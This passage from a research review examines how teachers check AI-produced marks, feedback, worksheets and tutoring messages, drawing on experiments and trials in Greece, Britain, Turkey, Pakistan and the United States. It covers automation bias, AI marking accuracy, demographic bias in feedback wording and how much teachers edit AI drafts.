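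A more basic limit is that every suggestion was wrong. A teacher who distrusted all suggestions and followed the checklist would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show how often teachers would replace a correct mark with a wrong one.

Unlike the Greek experiment, another experiment included people who saw no AI suggestion. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, on decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than people who had no AI. When they saw only the AI's verdict, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and lay people on about 76%. Expertise therefore helped only a little, and when the AI added a written explanation, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The decisions were about tutoring rather than marking,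 but the results suggest that a wrong suggestion can cause mistakes people would not otherwise make, an effect the Greek experiment could not measure.

An AI-detection report can also lower a teacher's mark without suggesting one. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers to mark the same course paper, accompanied by a made-up report on how much of it AI had written. The average score was 73 out of 100 with a report of 7% and 61 with a report of 87%. It fell to 52 when the 87% report also highlighted four ordinary sentences in red and included an instruction to review them.

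Some of that drop may have been deliberate, since a teacher who believes AI wrote a paper may think the student has earned less. But the teachers also rated the paper's logical structure lower, at 2.9 out of 7 with the highlighted 87% report and 4.5 with the plain 7% report. The argument was the same whoever had written it. Du and colleagues call this automation bias. But no group heard the same suspicion from a colleague, so their experiment can't separate trust in machines from the effect of any accusation.

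In two other studies, markers guarded against anchoring by judging the work before they looked at the AI's suggestion. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) required this order. Ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 essays, then saw the AI's scores, confidence and reasons, and could revise their own scores. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants at a university said they chose to work this way and used the AI as a second opinion. The software adopted none of the AI's suggestions by default. The assistants had also noticed that the AI tended to be stricter than they were, so they knew in which direction to correct it. This is their own account, though, and the Greek teachers' stated views of AI were a poor guide to what those teachers did.

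### How close AI marks come to human ones

A reluctant checker does more harm when the AI is wrong more often. AI can now be very accurate on exams with a detailed marking scheme. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 mark handwritten exams from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. On the 20 papers that AlGhamdi also marked, the AI's marks differed from AlGhamdi's by an average of 0.85 out of 20, and were usually higher. That is an error of about 4%, compared with 30% in the Greek scripts. The AI did worst on drawings, and it sometimes gave credit for answers that used the right keywords without showing understanding. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, was the only human marker, so the result shows agreement with one person's standard.

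The correlation between AlGhamdi's marks and the AI's was 0.97. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), which used two versions of GPT-4.1 to mark students' coding tests, also found a correlation of 0.97 with teaching staff's marks. A correlation that high means the AI ranked the students almost exactly as people did, but its marks could still differ from theirs. The average error was about 4 points out of 100 on one of the coding tests and 11 to 13 points out of 121 on the other.

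Newer models can be much further off. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects. All seven models gave lower marks than the teaching assistants, by an average of 6 points out of 100 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and up to 48 for GPT-6 Sol. For three of the models, the average gap was larger than the three points out of ten in the Greek experiment. Part of the gap may be because the models had no report on how the students' code ran and used a slightly different rubric. But current AI can clearly make harsh errors as large as the one Goulas and colleagues invented.

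Essays are harder for both people and AI to mark. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the AI picked the same degree class as the human markers for 63% of essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan.

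Human marks are an imperfect benchmark because markers disagree with each other. Corsi and colleagues cite older studies in which the correlation between two people marking the same work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. At Cambridge, the best model's correlation with the official marks was 0.67, well within that range. At the other two universities, agreement was near the bottom of the range or below it.

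All three models gave weak essays marks that were too high and strong essays marks that were too low. Averaging their marks did not reliably help because the models shared this error. Their marks also depended more on features of the language, such as vocabulary and sentence complexity, than human marks did.

The Greek scripts, in which work worth 8 and work worth 2 both got a 5, were an extreme case of this pattern. If the Greek result carries over to essays, the strongest students would lose the most, because they get the harsh AI marks that teachers are more reluctant to correct. Students can appeal against harsh marks but are unlikely to appeal against a mark that is too high. Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, randomly assigned short answers in American university courses to be marked by GPT-4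 or the instructor, and found only small differences between the two. Students could ask for any answer to be marked again, and did so for 1.4% of answers, never because they had received too many points.

A teacher also cannot assume that AI errors are always harsh:

- In FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays*, GPT-4o gave 13,121 school essays an average of 2.8 out of 6, while human raters gave them 3.7. It awarded three top marks where the humans had awarded 732.
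- In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI marks for essays averaged about 14 points out of 100 below human ones. Five example scripts brought the average within about 2 points, but the AI's marks then bunched together more than the human ones.
- A British study covered in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* found the opposite tendency, along with considerable differences on individual criteria.

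A teacher would therefore have to learn how the school's particular program tends to mark, and some programs may not mark consistently. Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026), in *Automated Grading with AI?*, found that two widely used marking tools gave varying marks to identical work. Corsi and colleagues' models, however, gave the same or similar marks each time.

A teacher who checks one essay at a time cannot detect some errors. According to FutureEd, GPT-4o took about a quarter of a point more off the essays of Asian American students than off those of other groups. The researchers could detect this because they had thousands of essays and the students' demographic information. A teacher with thirty essays cannot tell such a penalty from ordinary variation.

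The Greek teachers had an easier job than teachers who check essay marks, because they had a checklist showing the right answer. Current AI would probably mark that task well by itself. It is less reliable on essays, which have no such checklist, and careful people may disagree about whether an essay's mark is wrong.

Having people check only the marks the AI is likely to get wrong can reduce the work. AlGhamdi describes a calculus exam at ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, where researchers used GPT-5's marks only for items on which a statistical filter classed them as reliable. On those items, the AI's marks accounted for 95% of the variation in the human marks, up from 85% with no filter. But with the filter at that setting, people still had to mark about 70% of the items themselves.

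### Two trials without results so far

Members of the Greek team have registered two larger trials that would fill some of these gaps. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to show about 1,500 teachers several short pieces of student work, each with no suggestion, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI marks would be right and others wrong. The trial could show how far a suggestion moves teachers from the mark they would otherwise give, and whether they change correct AI marks to wrong ones. It was due to end in January 2026.

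The second trial is closer to real marking. AEA RCT Registry's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026) describes a plan for 3,000 teachers to mark a real student's handwritten answers. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant that the researchers had set up to be either fair or harsh. The researchers would also vary the student's name to see whether AI reduces or increases bias in marking. The trial was due to end in July 2026.

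Neither registration includes results. In August, Monash Business School still listed the work on bias among the team's future projects, and said the team was developing a programme to train teachers to oversee AI.

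## How often teachers change AI-written feedback

Some feedback platforms keep both the AI's draft and the version the teacher sent, so researchers can see what teachers change outside experiments. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,349 such pairs from 117 teachers on Tutoria, a platform for commenting on short written answers. The teachers sent 78% of the drafts unchanged.

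### What teachers did with the drafts

Suppose a chemistry student explains in two sentences why elements in the same column of the periodic table behave alike. The teacher reads the answer and tags it, or parts of it, as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Tutoria then sends the question, the answer and the tag to a large language model, which drafts a comment of about 43 words. The student sees a comment only after the teacher has accepted, edited or replaced the draft.

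Accepting a draft on Tutoria is less risky than accepting an AI's mark, because the teacher has already judged the answer by tagging it and the AI mainly puts that judgement into words. The draft can still be wrong, for example if it praises the student for a point they didn't make.

Teachers differed widely in how much they edited. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never changed a draft, while about a tenth changed roughly two-thirds or more of theirs. Some of those 57 may have had few drafts to change. Teachers averaged 11.5 drafts each, and a few had far more, so many probably had just a handful. If every teacher had changed drafts at the overall rate of 22%, a teacher with three drafts would have had a 47% chance of changing none.

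Most edits shortened the text. Edited drafts shrank from an average of 48 words to 41, and their meaning usually stayed close to the original. Teachers were more likely to edit drafts that gave long explanations than drafts that briefly corrected the student.

In a few edits, teachers overruled the AI. One teacher replaced a congratulatory message with a remark that the answer was generic and incomplete, and another added a warning about plagiarism. But because many edits were for length, the 22% probably overstates how often teachers corrected a mistake.

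The logs mix ordinary classes with controlled studies, and high school chemistry with university computer science, so they are a better guide to how people use this kind of tool than to how often schoolteachers in general edit AI feedback.

### Good drafts and unread drafts look the same

When a teacher leaves an AI-written draft unchanged, the log looks the same whether they read it and agreed or clicked "accept" without looking. Borchers and colleagues warn against treating acceptance as agreement or trust, since a teacher may accept a draft because they are short of time or think a small improvement isn't worth the effort.

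The study did not measure how many drafts were faulty, so the 78% that teachers sent unchanged doesn't show how many faults they missed. If 2% of the drafts had a serious fault, teachers could have caught every one and still sent 78% unchanged. If 30% did, at least 8% of all drafts went out with a serious fault, even if every edit fixed a faulty draft.

Researchers could test whether teachers check drafts by planting errors. For instance, the platform could congratulate a student whose answer the teacher had tagged as incorrect. Researchers would count how many teachers approved the message and block it before the student saw it. They could also measure how long teachers take to accept drafts. A 43-word draft takes about ten seconds to read, so a teacher who accepts one after two seconds has not read it properly. A longer delay is weaker evidence that the teacher read the draft, because the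 teacher may have been talking to a student. Experts could also reread a random sample of the unchanged drafts for errors that teachers had let through.

Borchers and colleagues tried to predict from a draft's text alone whether a teacher would edit it. Given one edited and one unedited draft, their best model could pick out the edited one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A platform could use such predictions to direct teachers to the drafts most likely to need work. But the model learned from what teachers had changed, so it would be poor at finding errors teachers overlook.

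In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) recorded times in a university machine learning course with 11 teaching assistants. The assistants marked each answer and clicked a button when they had finished. An AI-drafted comment then appeared for a random half of about 2,800 answers. Sending a comment was optional.

When assistants had a draft, the share of answers they commented on rose by 11 percentage points, and they spent an average of 10.6 seconds longer on the commenting stage. They evidently worked with the drafts, although some of the extra time went on comments they would otherwise have skipped. The comments they sent shared some, but not all, of the drafts' wording, scoring 0.60 on a scale of shared wording from 0 to 1. Graduate assistants stayed closer to the drafts (0.76) than undergraduates did (0.51).

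One assistant said that towards the end of the semester, under pressure to finish, they stopped reading the drafts. In this course, a student whose draft went unread would normally have got no comment. On a platform where teachers clear a queue of drafts by accepting them, a teacher under the same pressure could send unread comments to the whole class.

The drafts also worked as a check on the assistants, who said they would have lowered the grade on 3.9% of answers after reading them. One assistant rechecked an answer and confirmed that the AI had found an error they had missed. The figure doesn't show whether the other lower grades would have been right, and people can also defer to an AI that is too harsh, as the Greek teachers did.

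### A trial in which the comment boxes started empty

The Tutoria logs don't include an independent judgement of the AI's work, but one is available for FeedbackWriter, the program whose users said they treated the AI as a second opinion. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports a randomized trial of the program in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Each teaching assistant used FeedbackWriter for one of two essay assignments and a matching program without AI for the other, in random order. Students wrote a first draft and revised it after receiving comments.

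The course's rubrics had about 35 items for each essay. For every item, the AI highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement and suggested a comment. The assistant could reverse the AI's judgement with a click. The comment box stayed empty until the assistant inserted the AI's comment, inserted one from an earlier semester or wrote a new one.

The assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgements and kept the rest. To measure the AI's accuracy, the researchers had an expert judge 60 essays by hand. The expert disagreed with the AI on 15.4% of the rubric items. If the expert was right and those essays were typical, the assistants left at least four wrong judgements in every hundred uncorrected, which is more than a quarter of the AI's errors. This estimate is rough because it depends on one expert and a small sample.

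The errors that remained were probably skewed toward cases where the AI had wrongly marked a requirement as met. Assistants had less reason to check these, and one admitted that they "might skip over something". They found it easy to correct the AI when it wrongly marked something as missing, because they could find the passage. Several therefore preferred an AI that was too strict.

Assistants reversed about 4.7 of the AI's judgements per first draft on the first assignment but only 0.7 on the second. The researchers credit clearer rubrics, which any school could easily copy. But the groups had swapped programs, so different assistants were using the AI each time. The drop could also mean that assistants were checking less.

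The assistants inserted about one AI comment for every eight rubric items, so most of the AI's suggested comments never reached a student. They left 82% of the comments they inserted unedited, counting both AI comments and ones from earlier semesters. That is close to the 78% on Tutoria, but more reassuring because an assistant had picked each comment for a particular essay. A school choosing a feedback tool should therefore check whether AI comments reach students when the teacher does nothing.

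Students whose assistants had used the AI wrote better revisions, by about 5 percentage points or 0.50 standard deviations, but did no better on a later test of the same material. No group received the AI's comments unchecked, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the assistants' checking. Students in the AI group also got more comments, an average of 10.5 on the first draft of the first assignment, compared with 6.6. And the researchers scored the revisions with the same AI system that had judged the first drafts, so some students may have improved mainly by its standards.

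The assistants gave fuller feedback with the AI but spent about as long on each essay as they did without it. A school that bought such a program to reduce marking hours would have saved little or no time.

### What teachers and students say about AI grading

Teachers who have tried AI grading usually say that they keep the final decision. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 teachers in Washington State who tried the grading feature of the Colleague AI platform. An engineering teacher compared the AI to a new teaching assistant and added, "I still review and make final grading decisions." *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the same pilot, also says that teachers kept authority over final grades.

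According to the platform's logs, students submitted 936 pieces of work, and in the typical class the AI graded 92% of submissions. Tian and colleagues do not report how many of those grades the teachers changed, so readers must rely on the teachers' own accounts of how thoroughly they reviewed them. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on logs and teachers' reports and did not observe classes. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the platform.

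The teachers clearly looked at some of the output, because they complained about it in detail. One said the AI had marked some students out of 20 on a 10-point assessment. Another said it took off points for things that weren't in the rubric. In the survey, which 13 of the 19 teachers answered, 18% called the AI's feedback incorrect or misleading. A teacher can see these faults at a glance, but can truthfully say they review every grade and still miss a plausible mark that is two points too low.

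Editing AI-written feedback doesn't prove that a teacher read it carefully. One English teacher pasted the AI's feedback into a chatbot and asked for a single paragraph in "teacher voice". A log comparing the first draft with the final comment would show a heavy revision, although AI wrote both versions.

Students caught some problems. An eleventh-grade English teacher said that when warm comments came with a low score, students were confused and asked whether the grade was accurate. Students are well placed to notice such mismatches because each has only one piece of work to think about and a strong interest in the result. In some classes, they could see the AI's feedback before the teacher had reviewed it, so they were the first to check it.

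But students are an unreliable safeguard. They accept generous marks, and they may not notice a wrong explanation of a topic they have misunderstood. They also may not know which comments to question. Students interviewed at the end of the machine learning course generally told Mahinpei and colleagues that they couldn't tell which feedback the AI had helped to write.

Students also want a person to read their work for reasons besides accuracy. When a science teacher in the Colleague AI pilot asked a class whether AI could grade everything, all the students said no. They wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions, even though the teacher thought the AI gave better feedback. Mahinpei and colleagues interviewed nine students, and all of them preferred that a human stay involved. A teacher who approves AI drafts without reading them therefore breaks students' expectations, even if every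 draft is correct.

### Bias that no single comment reveals

Teachers would miss some faults in AI-written feedback even if they read every draft carefully. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested whether AI gives different feedback on the same essay depending on what it is told about the student who wrote it. They asked four language models to comment on each of 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade students as a middle school English teacher would. Then they repeated the request with one added sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White."

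Since the essays were identical, any consistent difference in the comments had to come from the added sentence. Tan and colleagues looked for words that appeared significantly more often under one description than under another. The table lists some of the most distinctive words.

| Description of the student | Compared with | Words the AI used more | Words the AI used less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, excellent, powerful, experience | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
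| Hispanic | White | English, formal, cultural, family | evidence, argument, claim, reasoning |
| Asian | White | culture, respect, academic, polished | evidence, claim, vague, confusing |
| Female | Male | love, empathy, appreciate, feel | specific, explain, data, claim |

The AI gave students described as Black more praise and less criticism. It told them their personal stories were powerful, while it pushed students described as white to improve their evidence and argument structure. Students described as Hispanic got more corrections of their English, much like those described as English language learners.

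Praise can encourage a student, and some teachers want feedback that reflects a student's background. But a student who hears less about weak evidence in their work may have less guidance for revising it. Tan and colleagues measured the wording of the feedback, not its effect on learning, so the size of any harm is unknown.

A teacher can't see this bias in a single comment because each comment, such as "Your personal story is powerful!", is reasonable by itself. To recognize the bias, the teacher would have to compare the comment with the one the same essay would have received if the student had been described differently, which the teacher never sees. In terms of the five conditions, the teacher has access to everything the AI wrote for the class but lacks the information needed to recognize the fault.

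Comparing students within a class doesn't solve the problem, because Maya may get more praise than Emily for writing a better essay. The differences in wording are also small. Describing the student as Black raised the 20 words most typical of that description from about 1% to 3% of the words counted. Even with identical essays, Tan and colleagues needed about 300 per description before their word lists became stable. Thirty different essays are far too few to detect such a difference, just as they are too few to detect the scoring penalty for Asian American students.

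Mei Tan, the lead author, told The Hechinger Report that teachers should review AI feedback before passing it on. Review could catch an openly stereotyped remark, such as one suggestion that a student write about community service empowering "young Black leaders", but it would do little about a gradual shift from criticism to praise. Teachers may also miss the bias because they share it. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that human teachers, especially white ones, overpraise minority students and hold back criticism.

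Teachers are unlikely to type a student's race into a feedback tool, so the effect is probably smaller in everyday use than in the experiment. When Tan and colleagues gave the AI only a name associated with a particular race or gender, the differences were smaller and less consistent. But a tool connected to a school's records may receive such details without the teacher entering them.

Removing those details would not remove every clue, because the essay itself can contain some. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) describes another test with 600 student essays, in which researchers swapped gendered words in the text. In every model they tested, changing male terms to female ones shifted the feedback more than the reverse. Feedback was also more controlling when essays had female terms and more supportive of the student's own choices when they had male terms.

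The company that makes a feedback tool can find this kind of bias much more easily than a teacher can. It can run hundreds of essays through the tool, changing only the description of the student, and compare the results. A teacher who tried this with one essay would learn little, since a language model often words its feedback differently each time anyway. The test also has to use the same model that the school uses. According to Education Week, the models that Tan and colleagues tested were common in classroom products such as MagicSchool and SchoolAI, but did not include the newest ones. A school can ask its supplier for test results on the current version, and ask again when the supplier changes the model.

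## A trial of AI-assisted lesson preparation in Turkey

A poor worksheet affects the whole class, unlike a poor comment on one student's work. Three quarters of the almost 3,400 teachers surveyed in New South Wales used AI to develop curriculum resources, according to the summary in *The Classroom AI Reality Check*. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, 2026) reports one of the first randomized trials of how this use of AI affects students.

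The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 in a private chain of middle and high schools in Turkey. The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools. Because teachers in the same department often share materials, the researchers randomly assigned whole subject departments, 85 in all, to one of three groups. One group taught as usual, another received an AI assistant, and the third received the assistant and weekly emails that reported each teacher's usage and encouraged them to keep using the assistant.

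The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used a database of materials from Turkey's official curriculum. It offered ready-made options for tasks such as planning lessons, writing exams and dealing with misconceptions, and teachers received an hour of training. They therefore had more help than a teacher who just opens a chatbot.

### What happened to the students

Students whose teachers had the assistant rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation, or interest in the subject for its own sake, was 0.11 standard deviations lower than in the control group. That drop would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. It was larger for students whose teachers had already used AI heavily.

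Average scores on external standardized exams did not change significantly. The researchers then looked separately at teachers whose classes had previously scored lower than those of colleagues in the same department. Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that achievement among these teachers' students fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183. Students of the stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and may have benefited slightly.

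These results are less certain than the number of students suggests. With 85 departments split into three groups, a few unusual departments could shift the averages. The researchers did not measure motivation or confidence at the start, so they relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable. Exam scores also bunched near full marks, which left little room for improvement, so the exam may have missed some benefit in the stronger classes.

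Teachers in the control group were free to use other AI tools, as Barshay (2026) points out in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. The trial therefore compared this assistant with whatever teachers would otherwise have done, which for some probably included using ChatGPT. If those other tools had similar effects, the trial understates the difference between teaching with AI and without it.

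By contrast, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review of causal studies, found AI support particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated educators. It cautions that the good studies cover a narrow range of uses, so an assistant that helps a weak tutor during a session may not help a weak teacher plan a course. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* describes another randomized trial of AI lesson planning, in 72 public schools, which may show whether the Turkish pattern holds outside private schools.

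### Did weaker teachers use the output as it came?

Alp Sungu, the lead researcher, suspects that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft and adapt it to their classes, while weaker teachers are more likely to use it unchanged. The assistant's logs are some evidence for this. About 66% of conversations produced materials such as homework, tests and syllabuses, and only 16% dealt with instructional support, such as help with misconceptions or differentiation. The median conversation had two prompts from the teacher. The researchers concluded that teachers "typically accepted AI-generated outputs with minimal iteration."

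But the logs only record what teachers did inside the assistant. A teacher could have copied a worksheet into Word and rewritten half of it there. Researchers who study AI-written feedback can compare the draft with what the teacher sent, but the Turkish team neither analysed the materials nor observed the lessons. A teacher may also get a good worksheet in two prompts, by asking for ten ratio problems and then for three harder ones. And a median for all teachers can't show that the weaker ones edited less.

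Some teachers describe much more checking than appears in the logs. EducationHQ's *Teachers spend 'ironic' amount of time re-working AI material* reports on interviews with 57 Australian and Swedish teachers, who said that using AI often meant continually checking and reworking its output, and sometimes rejecting it outright. Many were suspicious of colleagues who claimed to use it unaltered. These are teachers' own accounts, though, and few people would volunteer that they hand out worksheets without reading them.

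The losses in weaker teachers' classes could have other causes:

- The teachers may have checked as often as their colleagues but recognized fewer of the problems.
- They may have lost something by not preparing the lesson themselves. Kirschner argues that teachers come to understand the content and their students by choosing examples and anticipating misconceptions. If so, a teacher with a faultless AI-written plan could still be less ready to teach it.
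- The cause may lie partly with the students. A class can score low for reasons that have nothing to do with its teacher, and a worksheet that suits an average class may do more harm in one that has fallen behind.

Each cause would need a different remedy. More time would help a teacher who skips the check, but not one who reads the worksheet and can't see what is wrong with it. If the problem is lost preparation, even perfect checking would not solve it.

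The trial varied which teachers had the assistant but did not require any group to check its output carefully. If the losses are real, whatever checking the teachers did was not enough to prevent them, despite the training and the link to the official curriculum. But the trial can't show that careful checking would have failed. To find out, researchers could give every teacher the same assistant, give a random half of them paid time and instructions for checking, and keep both the AI's drafts and the materials that reached students.

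Sungu attributes the fall in motivation to AI-generated material losing the teacher's personal voice and to uniform lessons becoming "a bit more boring". This may be harder to prevent by checking, because comparing a worksheet with the answer key would not reveal either problem.

Teachers also had little reason to become more careful. On average, their views on whether AI helps or harms learning did not change. Those who had used it more before the trial became more pessimistic and those who had used it less became more optimistic, which could mean that experience lowered the heavy users' expectations or just that both groups moved towards the middle. Sungu and colleagues describe a principal-agent problem, in which a person who acts for others does not bear all the consequences of a bad choice. The teacher saves time right away, while any loss to students shows up weeks later in an exam,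 where nobody can trace it to a worksheet.

### What teachers check AI output against

A teacher can't check a worksheet without some idea of what a correct one looks like. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, about which parts of their work they would hand over to AI. The teachers generally gave AI a task when an external standard, such as a textbook or rubric, defined a correct result and they could apply that standard themselves.

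| Task | Accepted an AI draft or more | Used AI only for ideas, formatting or checking | Used no AI | Unclear | What teachers checked the result against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson plans | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Syllabus |
| Quizzes and tests | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Textbook |
| Quiz marking | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Rubric or answer key |
| Feedback to students | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Rubric and their own reading of the work |
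| Encouragement and emotional support | 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 | Knowledge of the student |
| Learning objectives | 0 | 10 | 1 | 2 | Their own goals for the class |

A computer science teacher asked AI for a twelve-question exam paper and found that only three or four of the questions matched the textbook, which the students' exams would follow. The teacher kept using AI to write exam papers and checked each one against the textbook.

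No teacher accepted AI-drafted learning objectives, although nine accepted at least a draft from AI for the rest of the lesson plan. Teachers use the objectives to judge everything else in the lesson. If AI wrote the objectives too, a teacher could confirm that every activity served its objective and still teach the class the wrong thing.

Teachers can also check AI output against what they know about a student, though this knowledge is rarely written down. One biology teacher used AI to colour-code students' marks by question, but refused to let a forecast from those marks decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital, which the marks could not show. Of the two teachers who accepted AI's help with encouraging students, one told the AI about the student's situation before asking for a draft, and the other weighed its suggestions against what the student was going through.

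Some teachers did not want AI to mark quizzes, even though quizzes have answer keys. Four of the five private-school teachers accepted AI marking, but only one of the six government-school teachers did. Those who refused wanted teachers to keep doing the marking themselves, and some expected students to see AI marking as a shortcut or a sign of laziness.

The interviews record only what teachers said they did or would do, and teachers may not follow their own rules about checking when they are busy. The Greek teachers distrusted AI but still left its harsh marks in place. Farooq and colleagues expect the pattern to differ where schools depend less on set textbooks and board exams. Teachers there have more freedom over what to teach, but less to check AI output against.

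### Checking outside one's own subject

A textbook helps only teachers who understand it well enough to make the comparison. One of the Punjab teachers, who had taught science for 17 years, had to teach differentiation, an unfamiliar topic, for an international school exam called the IGCSE. The teacher tried twice with AI's help and failed both times. The lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook. From then on, the teacher read the textbook first and used AI only after understanding the topic.

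The difficulty, as an older English trial hints, is that AI saves the most effort when a teacher doesn't know the subject. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) studied 259 science teachers of Years 7 and 8 in 68 schools. Those asked to use ChatGPT spent 56 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 31% less than the 82 minutes spent by those asked not to use generative AI. According to NFER's *Teacher Choices Trial Summaries*, teachers in the ChatGPT group who were less confident in their knowledge of science were more likely to spend less time preparing.

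One innocent explanation is that these teachers would otherwise have spent longer looking things up. They may also have checked less because they could not tell what needed checking, and the trial can't distinguish between the two. A panel of science teachers who did not know how the materials were made found no difference in quality, but fewer teachers than expected had sent in materials, and those who did probably chose their best.

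The teachers used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the trial is weak evidence of how often AI makes mistakes now. Its findings on teachers' habits may be more relevant today. The teachers rarely refined their prompts, and only about half found it easy to review what ChatGPT produced.

A school can partly make up for a teacher's lack of subject knowledge by asking someone else to check their work. At one of the Punjab schools, teachers submitted AI-assisted work to a coordinator for review. A history teacher covering physics could send a worksheet to a physics teacher, but that colleague would need time to read it.

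### Minecraft for a lesson on circles

Teachers can spot some AI errors without specialist knowledge. In *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, Aniefuna reports that AI suggested the game for a lesson on radius and diameter. Minecraft's world is made of blocks and has no true circles. A teacher who has seen the game would notice the problem at once, but one who knows only that students like it might not.

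In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded seven middle school teachers as they used ChatGPT to adapt 143 mathematics problems to students' interests. The teachers used 558 prompts, about four per problem, and many of the follow-up prompts made corrections. After ChatGPT turned a problem about a plane into one about a car, one teacher told it to make the driver obey the speed limit. Another pointed out that nobody can have half a coin. Teachers also objected to a problem that tracked a person's weight and to celebrities they considered unsuitable.

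These teachers judged the problems against their own knowledge of everyday life. When they didn't know something, such as what a YouTube subscription costs or whether children still like Takis (a snack brand), they sometimes asked ChatGPT. This saves a search, but it is a weak check because the same system wrote the problem.

Students added little to the checking. When asked whether a problem contained any mistakes about their interests, they gave 446 answers. Only 13 identified something unrealistic in the situation, and five questioned the numbers.

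The study shows that teachers can catch many kinds of error, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The researchers paid and trained the teachers, sat with them while they worked, and asked them to explain their choices. Walkington and colleagues warn that putting a teacher in the loop does not guarantee that the teacher will monitor the AI. Teachers also need mathematical and teaching knowledge, time, and the freedom to act on what they notice.

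Time ran short first. Each problem took about four minutes, so one new version of a ten-problem assignment would take 40 minutes, more than the English teachers saved in a week. The researchers had hoped for four versions of each problem, which would have taken two hours and 40 minutes per assignment, but they soon realized this was unworkable.

Many teachers have far less time than that. A mathematics teacher at a government school in Punjab had classes of 50 to 70 students, and duties such as polio campaigns and elections had caused a month of missed lessons. The teacher was among the most cautious about AI in the study, but predicted that colleagues returning to such a backlog would stop weighing the consequences of using it: "We won't even consider whether the effect is negative or positive."

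## A trial in which tutors approved every AI message

Few teachers with a backlog like that could check everything an AI tells each student. A British trial gave the job to experienced teachers working as remote tutors, who had to approve every AI message before a student saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools.

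### How the trial worked

The students' classes used Eedi's mathematics platform for one hour a week. A student working out 2r² − 4r for r = −2 might choose 0 instead of 16 by subtracting 8 rather than adding it. What happened after a mistake like this depended on two random assignments.

The researchers made the first assignment before the trial began, putting 91 students in a hint group and 74 in a tutoring group. When students in the hint group answered a question wrong, they read a short pre-written message about their mistake and tried again. In the tutoring group, a wrong answer opened a text chat with a tutor.

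The platform made the second assignment at the start of each chat. The tutor either wrote every message alone or supervised LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching, which drafted each message for the tutor to approve, edit or replace. The same student could get one kind of chat one week and the other kind the next, so the researchers could compare the two without needing hundreds of students. But this also means the trial can't show what effect months of either kind would have.

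All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and ten had taught for more than ten years. They had good conditions for oversight because they saw each draft before the student did, knew the subject, had set aside the time and could change anything. The questions also had known answers, and LearnLM received the correct answer and a description of the likely misconception, so it had less room for error than a chatbot that has to solve the problem first.

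### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. The share was 76.4% including messages with edits of only one or two characters, nearly always to an emoji. The median edit changed 59 characters.

| Main reason for the edit | Share of the 926 edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | LearnLM asked a student with the right answer to explain it. The tutor gave a short explanation instead. |
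| Clarity about facts or context | 33.6% | LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context". The tutor asked how many students were in the class. |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | The tutor changed "Okay" to "Great". |

LearnLM was instructed to guide students with questions, and it often kept asking after a student had understood. One tutor said that "quite often the students just got frustrated" and lost interest. Another liked to greet students they had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats.

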